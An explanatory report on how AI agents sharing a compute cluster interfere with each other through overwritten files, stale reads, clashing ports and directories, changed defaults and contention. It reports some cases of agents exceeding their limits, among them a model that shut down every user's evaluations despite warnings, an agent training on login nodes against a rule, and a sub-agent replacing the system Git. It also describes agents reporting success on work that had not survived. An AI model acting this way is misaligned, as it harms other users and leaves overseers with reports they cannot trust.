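# Interference and resource contention among many AI agents on one compute cluster

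## What do agents on one cluster share, and when does an accident come from their number?

AI agents that work on the same computers can disrupt one another's work through interference and resource contention. For example, one agent may overwrite a file that another is editing, or several hundred may together fill a disk. An agent here is an AI model that works towards a goal by running commands and tools in a loop, with little or no human input between steps. Agents that do research or write software often run on a cluster, which is many computers (nodes) networked into one shared facility.

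Computer scientists studied interference and resource contention in databases and operating systems long before AI agents existed, and supercomputing centres have always had users who get in each other's way. Some centres now have rules or advice specifically for agents. The *AI agent guide* for LUMI, a European supercomputer in Finland, recommends against running more than one agent. The University of Arizona's *Agentic AI* policy prohibits agents from submitting work to its machines without a person's approval. But much of the damage that agents do on a cluster doesn't depend on their number, and identifying the damage that does requires knowing what they share.

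### One agent's hour

Suppose a researcher asks an agent to test whether a lower learning rate (smaller adjustments at each step of training) improves a small language model. The software that starts agents, gives them tools and tasks, and collects their results is called the harness, and it runs on the cluster under the researcher's account. The model usually runs somewhere else. USC CARC's *AI Coding Agents* (2026) describes this arrangement at the University of Southern California, where the model runs in its provider's cloud and proposes one step at a time. The cluster carries out the step and returns the result, and the model proposes the next.

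The session starts on a login node, a machine for editing files and submitting work. Login nodes are few and crowded. According to a draft of LUMI's agent guide, tens of people share one login node, and at busy times over 100 do. With 100 active users, each has the equivalent of about one processor core and 10 gigabytes of memory, much less than a recent laptop has.

The agent starts by reading the code, which is stored on a shared file system, where every node can access the same directories. Dedicated metadata servers keep track of everyone's files, and every search has to query them. According to *Using Agentic Coding Assistants*, guidance from the US National Center for Atmospheric Research (NCAR), a single recursive search through a large directory tree can generate enough queries to slow the file system for all users.

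Next the agent changes one line in the training program's configuration file and submits a job, which is a program together with a request for processors, memory and time. The scheduler determines which job runs where and when. In Slurm, a common scheduler, one central process manages the queue for the whole cluster, and a smaller process on each node starts the work. Slurm does not automatically copy a job's program or data to the nodes, so those files must already be on the node's own disk or on a file system that all nodes can reach (SchedMD, *Quick Start User Guide*). A job that reads its configuration from the shared file system therefore reads whatever the file contains when the job starts, which may be hours after the agent edited it.

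*Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) is a case study of an agent on a shared Slurm cluster. The agent took under a minute to edit code or configuration and a few seconds to submit a job. The wait in the queue was highly variable and often the longest part of the cycle, and training took from minutes to days.

While waiting for a job to start, an agent may poll the scheduler, repeatedly asking whether the job has started. Each check sends a request to Slurm's central process. SchedMD's *squeue*, the manual page for the command that does the checking, warns that enough requests at once can slow that process or even deny service to others, and tells users not to run the command in loops. The agent in the case study avoided the problem by ending its turn after submitting each job.

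Once the job runs, it writes checkpoints, saved states of the model in training, so that a crash does not erase all its progress. For a model with a billion parameters, a checkpoint takes up 12 gigabytes at four bytes per number, counting the weights and the two running averages that the usual training method keeps for each weight. Saving one every ten minutes uses 72 gigabytes in an hour if nobody deletes the old ones. The agent may then hit a quota, a cap on how much a user or project can store or run. It may also hit a rate limit, a cap on requests per unit of time, for example on calls to the model provider. LUMI warns that an agent may not know about such limits on the machine it is using.

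### What a second agent shares with the first

How much a second agent shares with the first depends on whose agent it is.

| The second agent belongs to | It shares with the first |
|---|---|
| a stranger on the same cluster | login nodes, scheduler, metadata servers, disks, network, the supply of free nodes |
| a colleague on the same project | all of that, plus the project's directories, storage quota and budget of computing hours |
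| the same researcher | all of that, plus the home directory, personal caps on jobs and processors, credentials, and the right to cancel jobs |

Two agents working for the same researcher share the most, because all their commands run under one account. Unless the agents label their jobs, the queue doesn't show which agent submitted which job. A command that cancels all of the user's jobs cancels those of both agents.

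Agents do not share their context, the text that each model has in view while it works. In *Position: Multi-Agent Systems Should Prioritize Concurrency Control*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) distinguish local state from the environment by who can change it. An agent's context and reasoning are local because only that agent can alter them directly, while the file system is part of the environment because any agent can alter it. Problems start when an agent's context no longer matches the environment. For example, an agent that read a configuration file ten minutes ago still has the old text in its context, and nothing updates that text when another agent edits the file.

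### The one-at-a-time test

Interference happens when one agent's action changes the state on which another agent's work depends. Contention happens when agents together ask for more of a resource than is available. Neither is necessarily harmful. For example, a queue of waiting jobs is contention that schedulers are designed to handle. Harm from interference or contention is an interference accident if it would not have occurred had the same agents run one at a time.

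We can test whether a harm came from running the agents together by letting each agent and all its jobs finish before the next agent begins, while keeping the agents, their tasks and the rest of the cluster the same. If the harm disappears, it came from running them together.

Database theory has an earlier, precise version of this idea. Yang and colleagues explain that concurrent work counts as isolated if its outcome matches that of at least one serial execution, in which the participants take turns. Two agents can take turns in two orders, and three agents in six. Suppose one agent deletes a dataset that another needs. If the deletion comes first, the other agent fails even when the two run a week apart, so overlap is not the cause. The strict form of the test therefore requires that the harm occur in none of the possible orders. The database definition covers outcomes but not delays or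 refused requests, so a definition that also covers contention needs a broader notion of harm.

Nobody can rerun a real incident this way, so in practice the test is a thought experiment based on the logs, and the answer is sometimes unclear.

### Four cases

Two agents read the same version of a file. One fixes a bug and saves. A minute later, the other adds an option to its own copy and saves, which erases the fix (a lost update). If they had taken turns, in either order, the second agent would have read the first agent's version and built on it. This is a clear example of an interference accident because each agent did its own task correctly. If one user had instead asked for the file in Python and another had asked for it in Rust, one version would replace the other in any order, and the conflict would come from the instructions.

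**A thousand jobs fill a disk.** Suppose each job keeps one 12-gigabyte checkpoint and the disk has 10 terabytes free. The jobs need 12 terabytes in total, so writes begin to fail after about 830 checkpoints, including the writes of people who have nothing to do with the experiment. Whether this is an interference accident depends on whether each job deletes its checkpoint when it finishes. If it does, jobs run one at a time never need more than 12 gigabytes, and the full disk is an interference accident. If it doesn't, the disk fills after the same number of jobs even when they run one at a time, so the cause is the amount of work and the lack of cleanup. Running the jobs together only fills the disk sooner, though that can still matter a good deal to an administrator, who has one night to notice instead of several months.

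If a hundred agents independently make the same mistake, such as training on an outdated copy of a dataset, this is not an interference accident, because running the agents one at a time would still produce a hundred bad runs.

However, it is a strong assumption that copies of one model act independently. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that in an early version of one experiment, 30 agents running on the same model came online together to build a game, and 18 of them gave their git branch (a separate line of changes to the code) exactly the same name. Anthropic's explanation is that agents with the same model, similar software around it and similar context tend to act alike, so a bad decision by one is likely to be a bad decision by many. Such mistakes can occur together because they share a cause, and still fail the one-at-a-time test. The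 branch name, by contrast, was a good choice for any one agent and became a problem only because others chose it at the same moment. An agent that started later could have seen that the name was in use.

Anthropic's April 2026 system card, which reports its tests of Claude Mythos Preview, describes a case in which a researcher asked an earlier version of the model to end one evaluation on a server because that evaluation had stopped producing useful results. The model took down all similar evaluations, including those of every other user, despite specific warnings to be careful about this. Anthropic counted the incident among a few dozen significant ones in its internal use of the model, nearly all of them with earlier versions, and classed it as reckless rather than as the pursuit of a hidden goal.

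A single agent was enough to cause this accident, although the harm to its neighbours makes it look like interference. The loss would have been the same if that agent had been alone on a server full of evaluations that people had started. The answer is less clear if other agents had started the evaluations, because taking turns would then have saved them and the case would strictly meet the test. It is unclear from Anthropic's account who or what had started them.

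In borderline cases, it helps to ask whether each agent's action would have been acceptable had it been alone. This was true of the overwritten file, but in the Mythos Preview case one agent exceeded its instructions, so that incident is more usefully classed as a single-agent error with a wide reach. Purdue RCAC's *Acceptable Use & Etiquette*, the rules of Purdue University's computing centre, addresses the same kind of error by requiring agents to pause for the user's confirmation before they cancel other users' jobs. The agent in the Slurm case study once broke an explicit rule against training on login nodes, after which a wrapper script rejected such commands. NCAR's recursive search also belongs in this category, because one agent running it is enough to slow everyone down.

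### More actions, more overlap, more load

Adding agents can raise the number of accidents through three mechanisms, and they respond to different remedies.

More agents take more actions, so they make more errors in total even when the error rate per task stays the same. If one task in a thousand ends with an agent cancelling the wrong job, ten thousand tasks produce about ten such errors. Spreading the tasks over a longer period doesn't reduce that number, but better models and tighter permissions do.

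Two agents overlap when one uses a file between the other's reading it and writing to it. Ten agents form 45 pairs and a hundred form 4,950, though only pairs that use the same files count. The length of the gap between reading and writing matters as much as the number of pairs. Yang and colleagues point out that a model reasons for seconds to minutes while its tools finish in milliseconds, so an agent spends most of its time acting on information that others can change. On a cluster, waiting in the queue can stretch the gap to hours. Agents with separate directories avoid this kind of collision however many there are.

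Agents that have no files in common can still interfere with each other through load, when their total demand nears the fixed limit of a shared resource. For example, if a login node has about one core for each of its hundred users, and each user's agent compiles a program on four cores, the agents need about four times as many cores as the node has. An extra agent has almost no effect below the limit, but near it everyone slows down, including users who run no agents. These limits date from when clusters were used at a slower pace. *Towards Efficient HPC Systems for Agents* (2026) argues that batch jobs, priority queues, shared login nodes and fair-share accounting (which weighs a user's past consumption when ranking new jobs) all rest on assumptions about how fast people work.

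Counting accidents is not enough to separate these mechanisms, because a laboratory that goes from ten agents to a hundred will usually see more accidents of every kind. The number of accidents per completed task is more informative. The cleanest comparison would run the same hundred tasks on the same machines, once in sequence and once all together. Any extra accidents in the second run would have to come from overlap or load.

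## How do agents overwrite each other's files?

Agents working on the same files can spoil each other's changes in two ways. One is the lost update described above, in which a later save erases an earlier one. The other is the stale read, in which an agent acts on something it read before another agent changed it. A stale read leaves all the changes in place, but they may no longer be compatible.

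### Lost updates

Yang and colleagues give the example of a shared file called utils.py. One agent speeds up a function in it while another fixes a bug in a different function. The times in this timeline are illustrative:

| Minute | Agent A | Agent B | utils.py on disk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | reads the file | | original |
| 1 | | reads the file | original |
| 4 | saves its copy with the speed-up | | original + speed-up |
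| 6 | | saves its copy with the bug fix | original + bug fix |

The two changes were compatible, but only agent B's survives. Agent B saved its copy of the whole file, which still contained the old version of the function that agent A had just made faster, so the save overwrote agent A's change. The file system handles this as an ordinary save, and neither agent gets an error message. Agent A still has the faster version in its context and will probably report the speed-up as done.

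When more agents collide, more work is lost per collision. In *S-Bus*, Khan (2026) had four agents write to one shared entry in a store that keeps whichever version arrives last. Work was silently lost in all 20 trials. In a larger experiment under the same rule, the agents made 40 contributions per trial and 10 survived, as expected if all four start each round from the same version and only one agent's version is kept. Khan deliberately put the agents on a single entry, so these results show the effect of collisions but not their frequency. Lost updates also occur in software that people use. In *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*, Khan (2026) reproduced one in deer-flow, an agent application from ByteDance, with the project's own regression test.

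Whether agent B's save erases agent A's work depends on the tool B uses to save. According to Anthropic's *Tools reference*, the Edit tool in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, replaces one exact passage and leaves the rest of the file alone. If the file has changed since the agent last read it, the edit can still succeed if the passage matches the current text exactly and unambiguously. The tool then reports that the file contains other changes. Both changes in the timeline would survive this kind of edit. But agents can also rewrite files with shell commands, which bypass the Edit tool's checks. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* warns that two teammates editing the same file leads to overwrites, and recommends giving each a different set of files.

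### Stale reads

Separate sets of files don't prevent stale reads. In another example from Yang and colleagues, agent A writes a new program, main.py, that uses a function called f_A from utils.py. Meanwhile agent B is tidying up utils.py. Again the times are illustrative:

| Minute | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | reads utils.py and sees f_A | |
| 1 | starts working out main.py | reads utils.py |
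| 3 | | renames f_A to func_A and saves utils.py |
| 6 | saves main.py, which imports f_A | |

Each agent wrote only its own file and both saves are intact, but main.py now imports a function by a name that no longer exists. If agent B had finished before agent A started, agent A would have seen the new name. If agent A had finished first, agent B could have found the call in main.py and updated it, as long as it searched for uses of the function before renaming it.

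This mistake is easy to notice because main.py fails the first time anyone runs it. *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured one that is harder to notice, on a live cluster running Kubernetes, a system that manages services across machines. A faulty update had put three services on a bad image (a packaged version of a program), and agent A had to find and repair every affected service. Agent B had to prepare a canary for one of the three, a trial copy that would later take a small share of real traffic. The canary was supposed to use the same image as the service.

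Agent A listed the services before the canary existed. At 4.5 seconds, agent B read the service's image, which was still the bad one, and used it to create the canary at 6.1 seconds. At 8.2 seconds, agent A repaired the three services on its list. Both agents reported success, but the canary kept the bad image. The canary wasn't receiving traffic yet, so no alarm went off.

This case passes even the strict form of the one-at-a-time test. If agent A goes first, the canary copies a repaired image, and if agent B goes first, agent A finds the canary and repairs it too. Lyu and colleagues conclude that no stronger model would have acted differently, since every step was correct when the agent took it. That seems slightly too strong, because agent A's closing check listed the new canary and the agent decided it was outside the incident. A more suspicious agent could have looked at the canary's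 image.

Lyu and colleagues built ten pairs of tasks, each designed to produce a conflict, and ran each pair ten times. Without any coordination, only 13% of the trials ended in a state that the two agents could have reached by taking turns. In Khan's study of concurrency anomalies, agents produced stale results in 1%, 35% or 100% of sessions, depending on the workload. Khan had engineered the workloads that gave 1% and 100%. Neither study estimates how common stale reads are in normal work, but Khan's results show that their frequency depends strongly on how a task makes agents share data.

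### Why agents are more exposed than ordinary programs

Ordinary programs can make the same mistakes, and database designers have spent decades preventing them. Agents are more likely to make them, mainly because they take so long between reading a file and writing to it. Lyu and colleagues point out that an agent's equivalent of a database transaction takes far longer because the agent spends most of that time generating text.

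Agents also read widely, for instance by searching an entire code repository before changing one function, so an edit almost anywhere can make part of their context out of date. A database can lock the data a transaction has read, or check before saving whether it has changed, but an ordinary shared directory does neither by default.

### The chance that a file changes in the meantime

A simple model shows how much the gap matters. Suppose each agent edits a certain file at an average rate λ, at random moments. When one of n agents reads the file, the other n−1 together edit it at a rate of λ(n−1). In a very short slice of time dt, the chance that one of them edits it is λ(n−1)dt. For the file to stay unchanged through a gap of length T, every slice has to pass without an edit. Multiplying the chances for all the slices gives exp(−λ(n−1)T), so the chance of at least one edit during the gap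 is

P = 1 − exp(−λ(n−1)T)

If each agent edits the file once every ten hours and the gap is six minutes, then λT is 0.01. With 10 agents the chance is 1 − exp(−0.09), or about 9%. With 100 agents it is 1 − exp(−0.99), or about 63%. In the table, the editing rate stays the same and the gap varies.

| Time between reading and writing | 2 agents | 10 agents | 100 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 milliseconds (a fast program) | 1 in 3.6 million | 1 in 400,000 | 1 in 36,000 |
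| 1 minute | 0.2% | 1.5% | 15% |
| 6 minutes | 1% | 9% | 63% |
| 2 hours | 18% | 83% | nearly 100% |

Ten slow agents editing at this rate collide regularly, whereas even a hundred fast programs would hardly ever do so. The last row is realistic for a job that waits in the queue before it reads its configuration. When the chance of a collision is small, it is roughly proportional to both the gap and the number of other agents, so halving either roughly halves it.

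The editing rate is for a single file, and for most files it is close to zero. A file that every agent edits, such as a shared configuration or a list of results, can have a much higher rate. If an agent depends on several files, their rates add up. If each agent edits each of twenty files once every 200 hours, the total risk is the same as for one file that each agent edits once every ten hours.

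The formula assumes that agents edit independently, at a steady rate, and at times unrelated to when the reader is working. Real agents often don't work this way. If a harness starts 50 agents at once on related tasks, they are likely to read and edit the same files in the same few minutes, and the actual chance will be higher than the formula gives. If somebody has divided the files between the agents, the chance will be lower, perhaps zero.

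P is also the chance that something changes, not that the change does harm. Lyu and colleagues note that most overlaps in what agents read and write are harmless, for example when one agent appends a line to a log that another has only scanned.

### Overwrites in 2,124 coding runs

*When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on how overwrites compare with other failures. It covers three coding agents that can run sub-agents in parallel. Claude Code ran on Claude Opus 5, OpenAI's Codex on GPT-5.4, and Moonshot AI's Kimi Code on Kimi K3. In each, the main agent decides during the task whether to start sub-agents, how many to start, and what work to give them.

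The researchers took 354 programming tasks from five benchmarks. A hundred came from SWE-bench Verified, where the agent fixes one specific problem in an existing project. The other 254 were much larger, such as rebuilding an entire program or making a series of dependent changes to a project. Each of three agents attempted every task twice, once with parallel sub-agents available and once without, under the same prompt, environment and time budget. The 2,124 runs cost about $20,800.

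To find out what went wrong, annotators read the complete records of all 1,062 runs in which sub-agents were available and compared each with the same agent's run on the same task without sub-agents. Two annotators first listed the failure patterns they found in 50 runs. Two of three annotators then independently labelled each run with every pattern that applied. Their agreement was 0.77 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. They discussed their disagreements, and a senior author settled those that remained.

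They found 804 instances of failure patterns in 650 runs:

| Type of failure | Instances | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Shared files, environments and merging | 267 | 33.2% |
| Managing sub-agents after they start | 233 | 29.0% |
| Dividing and assigning the work | 229 | 28.5% |
| Passing on information | 75 | 9.3% |

Of the 267 instances in the top row, 213 were concurrent writes and 54 were contaminated environments. Most of the concurrent writes (120) overwrote the deliverable, the output the run was supposed to produce. Another 42 were collisions in the same file.

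In one of these runs, Codex had to port code to Rust. The main agent wrote and built the program, but a sub-agent then replaced the main source file and the build settings with versions that used a different layout. The main agent noticed and had to reconcile the two designs. This created extra work, but the finished program passed the official test.

These percentages are shares of the failures the annotators found, not accident rates. If sub-agents finished on time more often, the share of overwrites would rise even if agents overwrote each other as often as before. If the annotators gave each label at most once per run, as their procedure suggests, between 120 and 213 of the 1,062 runs (11% to 20%) included a concurrent write that they classed as a failure. This is a share of runs, not a rate per agent or per hour, and it comes from coding tasks with sub-agents under one main agent, which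 may differ from separate research agents on a cluster.

Agents can collide even when only a few run at once. Concurrent writes made up 62.9% of the failure instances for Codex, which used the fewest sub-agents. On average, its sub-agents peaked at between one and three running at once, depending on the group of tasks. The collisions probably occur because Codex's main agent keeps working on the program while its sub-agents run, so even a single sub-agent can conflict with it.

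Comparing runs with and without sub-agents gave mixed results. With sub-agents available, Claude Code's overall success rate was 11.9 percentage points lower, while Codex's was 2.3 points higher, though the Codex difference was not statistically significant. Claude Code's success rate rose from 7.1% to 21.4% on the 28 longest tasks but fell from 83% to 59% on SWE-bench Verified. Runs with sub-agents used between 1.41 and 3.31 times as many tokens (the units of text that models process) and took longer on average. We can't attribute the losses to overwrites alone, because switching on sub-agents also changes how an agent plans and spends its time. The comparison also didn't test the same sub-agents doing the same work one at a time.

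### What one overwrite can destroy

The overwrite in the Rust task caused only some extra work, but one at Kyoto University in December 2021 destroyed part of several research groups' data. No AI agent was involved at Kyoto, but in both cases one party replaced a file while another was still using it.

The university's supercomputer had a backup script that also deleted log files older than ten days. While improving the script, the computer's supplier, Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), renamed a variable that told the delete command where to look. According to HPE's letter of apology, published by the university and translated by the technology news site The Stack, HPE installed the new script over the old one while the old one was still running. The system loaded the new text partway through, so the rest of the run used undefined variables. In a shell script, an undefined variable normally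 counts as empty text, and a path built from one can point to a different directory. The command meant to delete old logs deleted users' files.

Kyoto University's *Data loss in storage* (2021) reports that the deletions went on for 43 hours, from the afternoon of December 14 to midday on December 16. They removed about 34 million files (77 terabytes) belonging to 14 research groups, four of which could not recover their files from backup.

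The run deleted users' files because it executed a mixture of the old and new scripts that nobody had written or tested. Neither version was meant to do this, so installing the new script before or after the run would have avoided the loss. Agents can create similar mixtures whenever they edit a script or a set of related files that another agent's job is still reading.

The four groups could not recover their files from the backups because the system copied one storage area to another at regular intervals, including any deletions. Gizchina's *Japan's Kyoto University Lost 77TB Important Data* (2021) translates a statement in which the university explains that it could not restore areas where a backup had run after the files disappeared. According to Kyoto University's *Notice of Resumption of Backups of the Supercomputer Systems*, the university replaced the faulty part of the program with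 a method that deletes nothing, and changed the backups to keep deleted files for about a week.

### Why silent overwrites may cost more

A one-week recovery window is enough when millions of files vanish and people notice within two days. Silent overwrites can go unnoticed for much longer, and in research they can produce results that look normal.

For example, an agent might be testing whether a lower learning rate improves a language model. It changes the rate in a shared configuration file from 0.0003 to 0.0001 and submits a job. While the job waits in the queue, a second agent, which read the file before that change, saves its own copy with a change to how often the program prints its progress. This resets the learning rate to 0.0003. The job then starts, reads the file and trains without any error. The first agent compares the result with an earlier run at 0.0003, finds almost no difference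 because both runs used the same rate, and wrongly reports that lowering the learning rate has no effect.

The second agent's save wastes an eight-hour training run. If it had broken the file, the job would have crashed at the start, and the first agent could have repaired the file and resubmitted the job within minutes. If other agents rely on the false result and start ten more eight-hour runs before anyone notices, another 80 hours may be wasted. People may never notice the error, because "no effect" is a common and believable outcome.

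Agents can also conflict through stale reads. In an example from Khan's *S-Bus* paper, two agents read a description of a database, and a third then switches the project to a different kind of database. The first two then write a migration script and a set of tests for the old one. Their work is internally consistent and produces no error, but it is for the wrong database.

Some silent overwrites are minor, and a visible crash near the end of a long training run can waste a lot of compute. The case for worrying more about silent overwrites also rests on examples, because the studies above counted conflicts and failures without tracing the later effects of the undetected ones. Still, a visible failure usually stops the work that depends on it, while a silent one lets that work continue. Programming tasks often come with tests that expose a bad merge, but an experiment usually has no known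 correct answer to check against.

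## How do conflicting job settings and shared environments break runs?

Agents can break each other's runs without editing each other's files. Every job depends on things outside its own code, such as an output directory, a network port, installed packages and the defaults in a shared configuration file. When two jobs need incompatible things from one of these, at least one runs under conditions its agent didn't choose. *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) points out that agents with their own copies of the code still share ports, databases and external services unless a team separates those too.

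These clashes are easy to misdiagnose. If there is an error message, it usually appears in the affected job and names that job's files. The other job isn't in the agent's context, so the agent looks for a bug in its own work.

### Two jobs with one output directory

An agent often starts a new experiment by copying the last command and changing one setting. If the output directory stays the same, both jobs write to it. The AI chip maker Cerebras' help page *Running jobs in parallel with the same model_dir causes issues* warns that parallel runs can then overwrite each other's model data.

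Jobs can end up sharing a directory by accident. Oxford Physics' *Running multiple Matlab jobs at the same time* describes a fault in MATLAB, a program for numerical computing. MATLAB is supposed to give each job its own number and settings folder, but jobs that start close together can get the same ones. They then write to the same temporary file and corrupt it. The user occasionally sees a message that the file may be corrupt, with no mention of another job. An agent would probably suspect the disk or its own code for saving files. If it reran the job alone, the error would disappear, and the agent might dismiss it as a temporary glitch.

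A reused checkpoint directory can do more damage because it may not produce an error message. PyTorch's *torchrun (Elastic Launch)* (2026), the manual page for a tool that launches training jobs, recommends that a training script load its checkpoint before it starts training. If a second agent then tests a new learning rate with the same checkpoint path, its script can load the first agent's half-trained model. The new run then starts with an unusually low error, which the agent may credit to the new learning rate. This would happen even if the first job had finished a week earlier, whereas the MATLAB fault occurs only when jobs start at nearly the same time.

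*Job work directory*, guidance from Norway's national computing service, Sigma2, suggests naming each job's directory after its Slurm job number, and Oxford Physics recommends the same for MATLAB. This gives each directory a different name because one scheduler assigns all the numbers.

Agents also create temporary directories that no scheduler tracks. In one of the runs that Li and colleagues examined, Claude Code was rebuilding a command-line program called clog-cli. Two of its sub-agents, one working on Markdown and the other on JSON, each deleted and recreated the directory /tmp/t1 to hold their test data. The JSON sub-agent did this after the Markdown sub-agent had set up its data, and the Markdown sub-agent carried on with the wrong data without realising it. Because the path still existed, any strange test result would have looked like a bug in the Markdown code. If the two had run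 one after the other, each would have recreated the directory before using it and neither would have had a problem.

### Why agents choose the same names

The name /tmp/t1 is an obvious choice for a temporary test directory, and copies of one model tend to make the same obvious choices. In the Anthropic experiment where 18 of 30 agents gave their git branch the same name, the name was "mvp-game-loop". (MVP stands for minimum viable product, a first working version.)

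Chance alone can't explain this. Suppose 30 agents choose independently from 1,000 equally likely names. The probability that all the names differ is

(999/1000) × (998/1000) × … × (971/1000) ≈ 0.64

At least two agents would therefore pick the same name only a little over 35% of the time, and usually just two would match. The chance of 18 or more agents picking the same name is about 1 in 10^43.

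Agents, like human programmers, favour some names over others. A more realistic estimate gives each agent about an 18 in 30 chance, or 60%, of choosing that name. Two agents would then both choose it 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of the time, which is about how often thirty agents would clash if they picked at random from a thousand names. The estimate comes from a single run in which the agents started together, and Anthropic expects agents with more varied backgrounds and contexts to behave less alike.

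When two agents push different work to a branch of the same name, Git normally rejects the second push because the branch contains changes that the second agent doesn't have. An agent unaware of the other may mistake those changes for leftovers from its own earlier work and force the push, which overwrites them. Anthropic doesn't report whether the matching names led to any lost work.

### Two services on one port

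A port is a number that directs network traffic to a particular program on a machine. Normally only one program at a time can listen on a given port. If two agents on one node both start a test server on port 8000, the second server fails with an "address already in use" error. The error is fairly clear, so an agent that reads it can choose another port.

However, the agent may miss the message if it starts the server in the background and goes straight on to its tests. The tests then connect to the other agent's server on port 8000 and run against the other agent's code. The agent may spend an hour looking for a bug that its own program doesn't have, or the tests may pass and lead it to report that a feature works when its own server never ran.

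Training jobs on the same machine can also conflict if they use the same network port. The processes in a torchrun job find each other through a network address, which uses port 29400 if the user gives a node's address without a port. PyTorch warns that separate jobs on one machine need different ports to avoid conflicts "or worse, two jobs being merged as a single job". If a job allows nodes to join while it runs, torchrun stops all the existing processes when one joins and restarts them as part of a larger group. An agent whose job merged with another in this way would see its training restart and find no cause in its own code.

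Jobs that share such an address can also run normally until one of them finishes. The others then lose their connection and stop with a broken pipe error. The finished job's successful exit caused the failure, but it appears only in that job's log. Torchrun's error report doesn't show it, because the report's "Root Cause" is the failed job's own earliest process error on each node.

### Upgrades and changed defaults

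Agents that work for the same researcher often share one set of installed packages. Suppose agent A needs a new feature and upgrades PyTorch, the library that trains the researcher's models, to version 2.6. That version changed how the torch.load function reads saved files. *BC-Breaking Change*, the developers' notice from November 2024, explains that the old default could run code hidden in a file, so the new default loads only model weights and other simple data. The change was a sensible security measure, but PyTorch said it breaks backward compatibility.

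Agent B hasn't changed anything, and its running job continues as before because it has already loaded the old version. When the job restarts, perhaps a day later, it may fail to load a checkpoint that also contains a custom Python object. The delay makes the upgrade harder to suspect, and the error concerns the checkpoint, so agent B may conclude that the file is damaged and retrain the model from scratch.

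Agent B would still have hit the error if agent A had finished before agent B began, so the failed load doesn't pass the strict one-at-a-time test. If their work overlaps, agent B may also run its baseline before the upgrade and the comparison after it. The two runs then differ in PyTorch version as well as learning rate, and agent B will probably attribute any difference in results to the learning rate. Python loads some modules only when a program first needs them, so a job running during the upgrade may also end up with a mixture of old and new code, as happened with the backup script at Kyoto University.

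In an extreme case that Li and colleagues found, a sub-agent replaced the system's Git program, and later commands in the same run that called Git used the modified version. An agent that got strange output from Git would have had little reason to suspect the program. As with the upgrade, the change would have affected later agents even if they had taken turns, so it is closer to one agent's error with wide effects than to a problem caused by many agents running at once.

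A changed default is even harder to notice than a changed program. A shared configuration file supplies a value for every setting that a job leaves out. If one agent doubles the default batch size (the number of examples per training step) for its own experiment, every later job that doesn't specify a batch size gets the new value. The other agents can't detect the change by comparing today's command with yesterday's, because the two are identical.

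Deleting a line can have the same effect. A Kubernetes configuration file can specify how many copies of a service should run. According to Kubernetes' *Horizontal Pod Autoscaling*, if that number is removed and the file is applied, Kubernetes returns to the default of one copy and shuts down the rest. *Kivi* (Liu, Lim et al., 2023) lists a user-reported case in which this left a service with too few copies. The agent that applied the file would see only a successful update, while another agent testing the service would see it slow down.

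### Controllers that undo each other's changes

The Kubernetes documentation nevertheless recommends leaving the number of copies out of the file when an autoscaler manages the service, and describes a safe way to remove it. An autoscaler is a controller, a program that repeatedly compares a system's state with a target and corrects any difference. It adds copies when the service is busy and removes them when it is quiet. If the file also contains a number, every update to the file overwrites the number the autoscaler set.

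For example, suppose the autoscaler aims for each copy to use 60% of the processor time it requested, and the current load requires nine copies. An agent changes an unrelated setting in a file that says three, and applies it. By default, the autoscaler checks every 15 seconds and can add either four copies or as many as are already running, whichever is more:

| Event | Copies running | Processor use per copy |
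|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 9 | 60% |
| Agent applies the file | 3 | 180% |
| Autoscaler's next check | 7 | 77% |
| Check 15 seconds later | 9 | 60% |

This assumes that the processors can supply the extra time and that new copies are ready immediately, so recovery takes longer in practice. If the agent applies the file every few minutes while working on it, the service keeps dropping to a third of its capacity. The agent also sees nine copies where its file specifies three, so it may decide that the update failed and apply it again.

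Controllers can also get stuck in a loop without any further updates. Liu and colleagues describe a Kubernetes cluster with five nodes and ten copies of a program. The scheduler had two preferences, to spread the copies evenly and to use certain nodes, but it couldn't satisfy both. Because even spreading was optional for the scheduler, it placed all ten copies anyway. Another controller, the descheduler, enforced even spreading as a strict rule and evicted the copies that broke it. A third controller replaced them to keep the total at ten, the scheduler placed the replacements, and the cycle repeated endlessly. An agent whose program was running there would see it repeatedly start normally and then stop, and might reasonably suspect a crash in its own code.

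Liu and colleagues built a tool that searches the possible orders in which controllers can act. They used it to reproduce this loop with only three nodes and six copies, and none of the other failures they reproduced needed a larger cluster. So two incompatible targets are enough to cause this kind of accident, although adding agents with different instructions makes it more likely that some pair of targets will conflict.

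*Kivi* attributes such loops to controllers that share the cluster's state but have no agreed overall goal. *Icebergs in the Clouds* (2012) had already warned that controllers run by different cloud companies could send all the traffic back and forth between two servers, halving their combined capacity. This might be impossible to predict, because each company keeps its control methods secret. Agents working for different users also can't see each other's instructions, and they may misread a conflict as hostility. When Anthropic gave three agents contradictory instructions for one program, they quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose.

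### Correct parts with mismatched assumptions

Cloud outages provide better evidence on how often systems that each work correctly fail together. *Fail through the Cracks* (Tang, Bhandari and colleagues, 2023) studies "cross-system interaction failures", in which two systems each follow their own specification but make different assumptions about how they interact. The definition excludes failures caused only by competition for hardware.

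The researchers collected public reports of 55 incidents. They took 20 recent ones each from Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure, and all 15 for which Amazon Web Services had published a detailed summary. Eleven of the incidents (20%) were cross-system interaction failures. These failures lasted from 10 minutes to 19 hours, with a median of 106 minutes, and eight also disrupted other services.

In one Google incident, a monitor that was no longer registered reported a resource usage of 0 for the system that handles user IDs. The quota system treated the 0 as the expected load and cut that system's quota, causing an outage that also affected Gmail and YouTube. Engineers looking only at the user-ID system would have found a resource shortage that nothing in its own code explained.

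Cloud companies usually publish reports only on their most serious incidents, so the 20% is a share of major published outages, not the rate at which systems clash. Many of the reports give few technical details, so Tang and colleagues had to use their judgement in classifying them. The figure also describes conventional software, so we can't use it to estimate how often agents' settings conflict.

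The researchers examined 120 such failures in seven widely used open-source systems. In one, the data-processing program Flink requested containers (packaged environments for running its work) from the resource manager YARN and repeated the request every half second. Flink's developers had assumed that YARN would respond within that time. When YARN took longer, Flink requested all the outstanding containers again, plus more, until it had requested over 4,000. An agent makes the same mistake when it resubmits a job because the first submission hasn't yet appeared in the queue.

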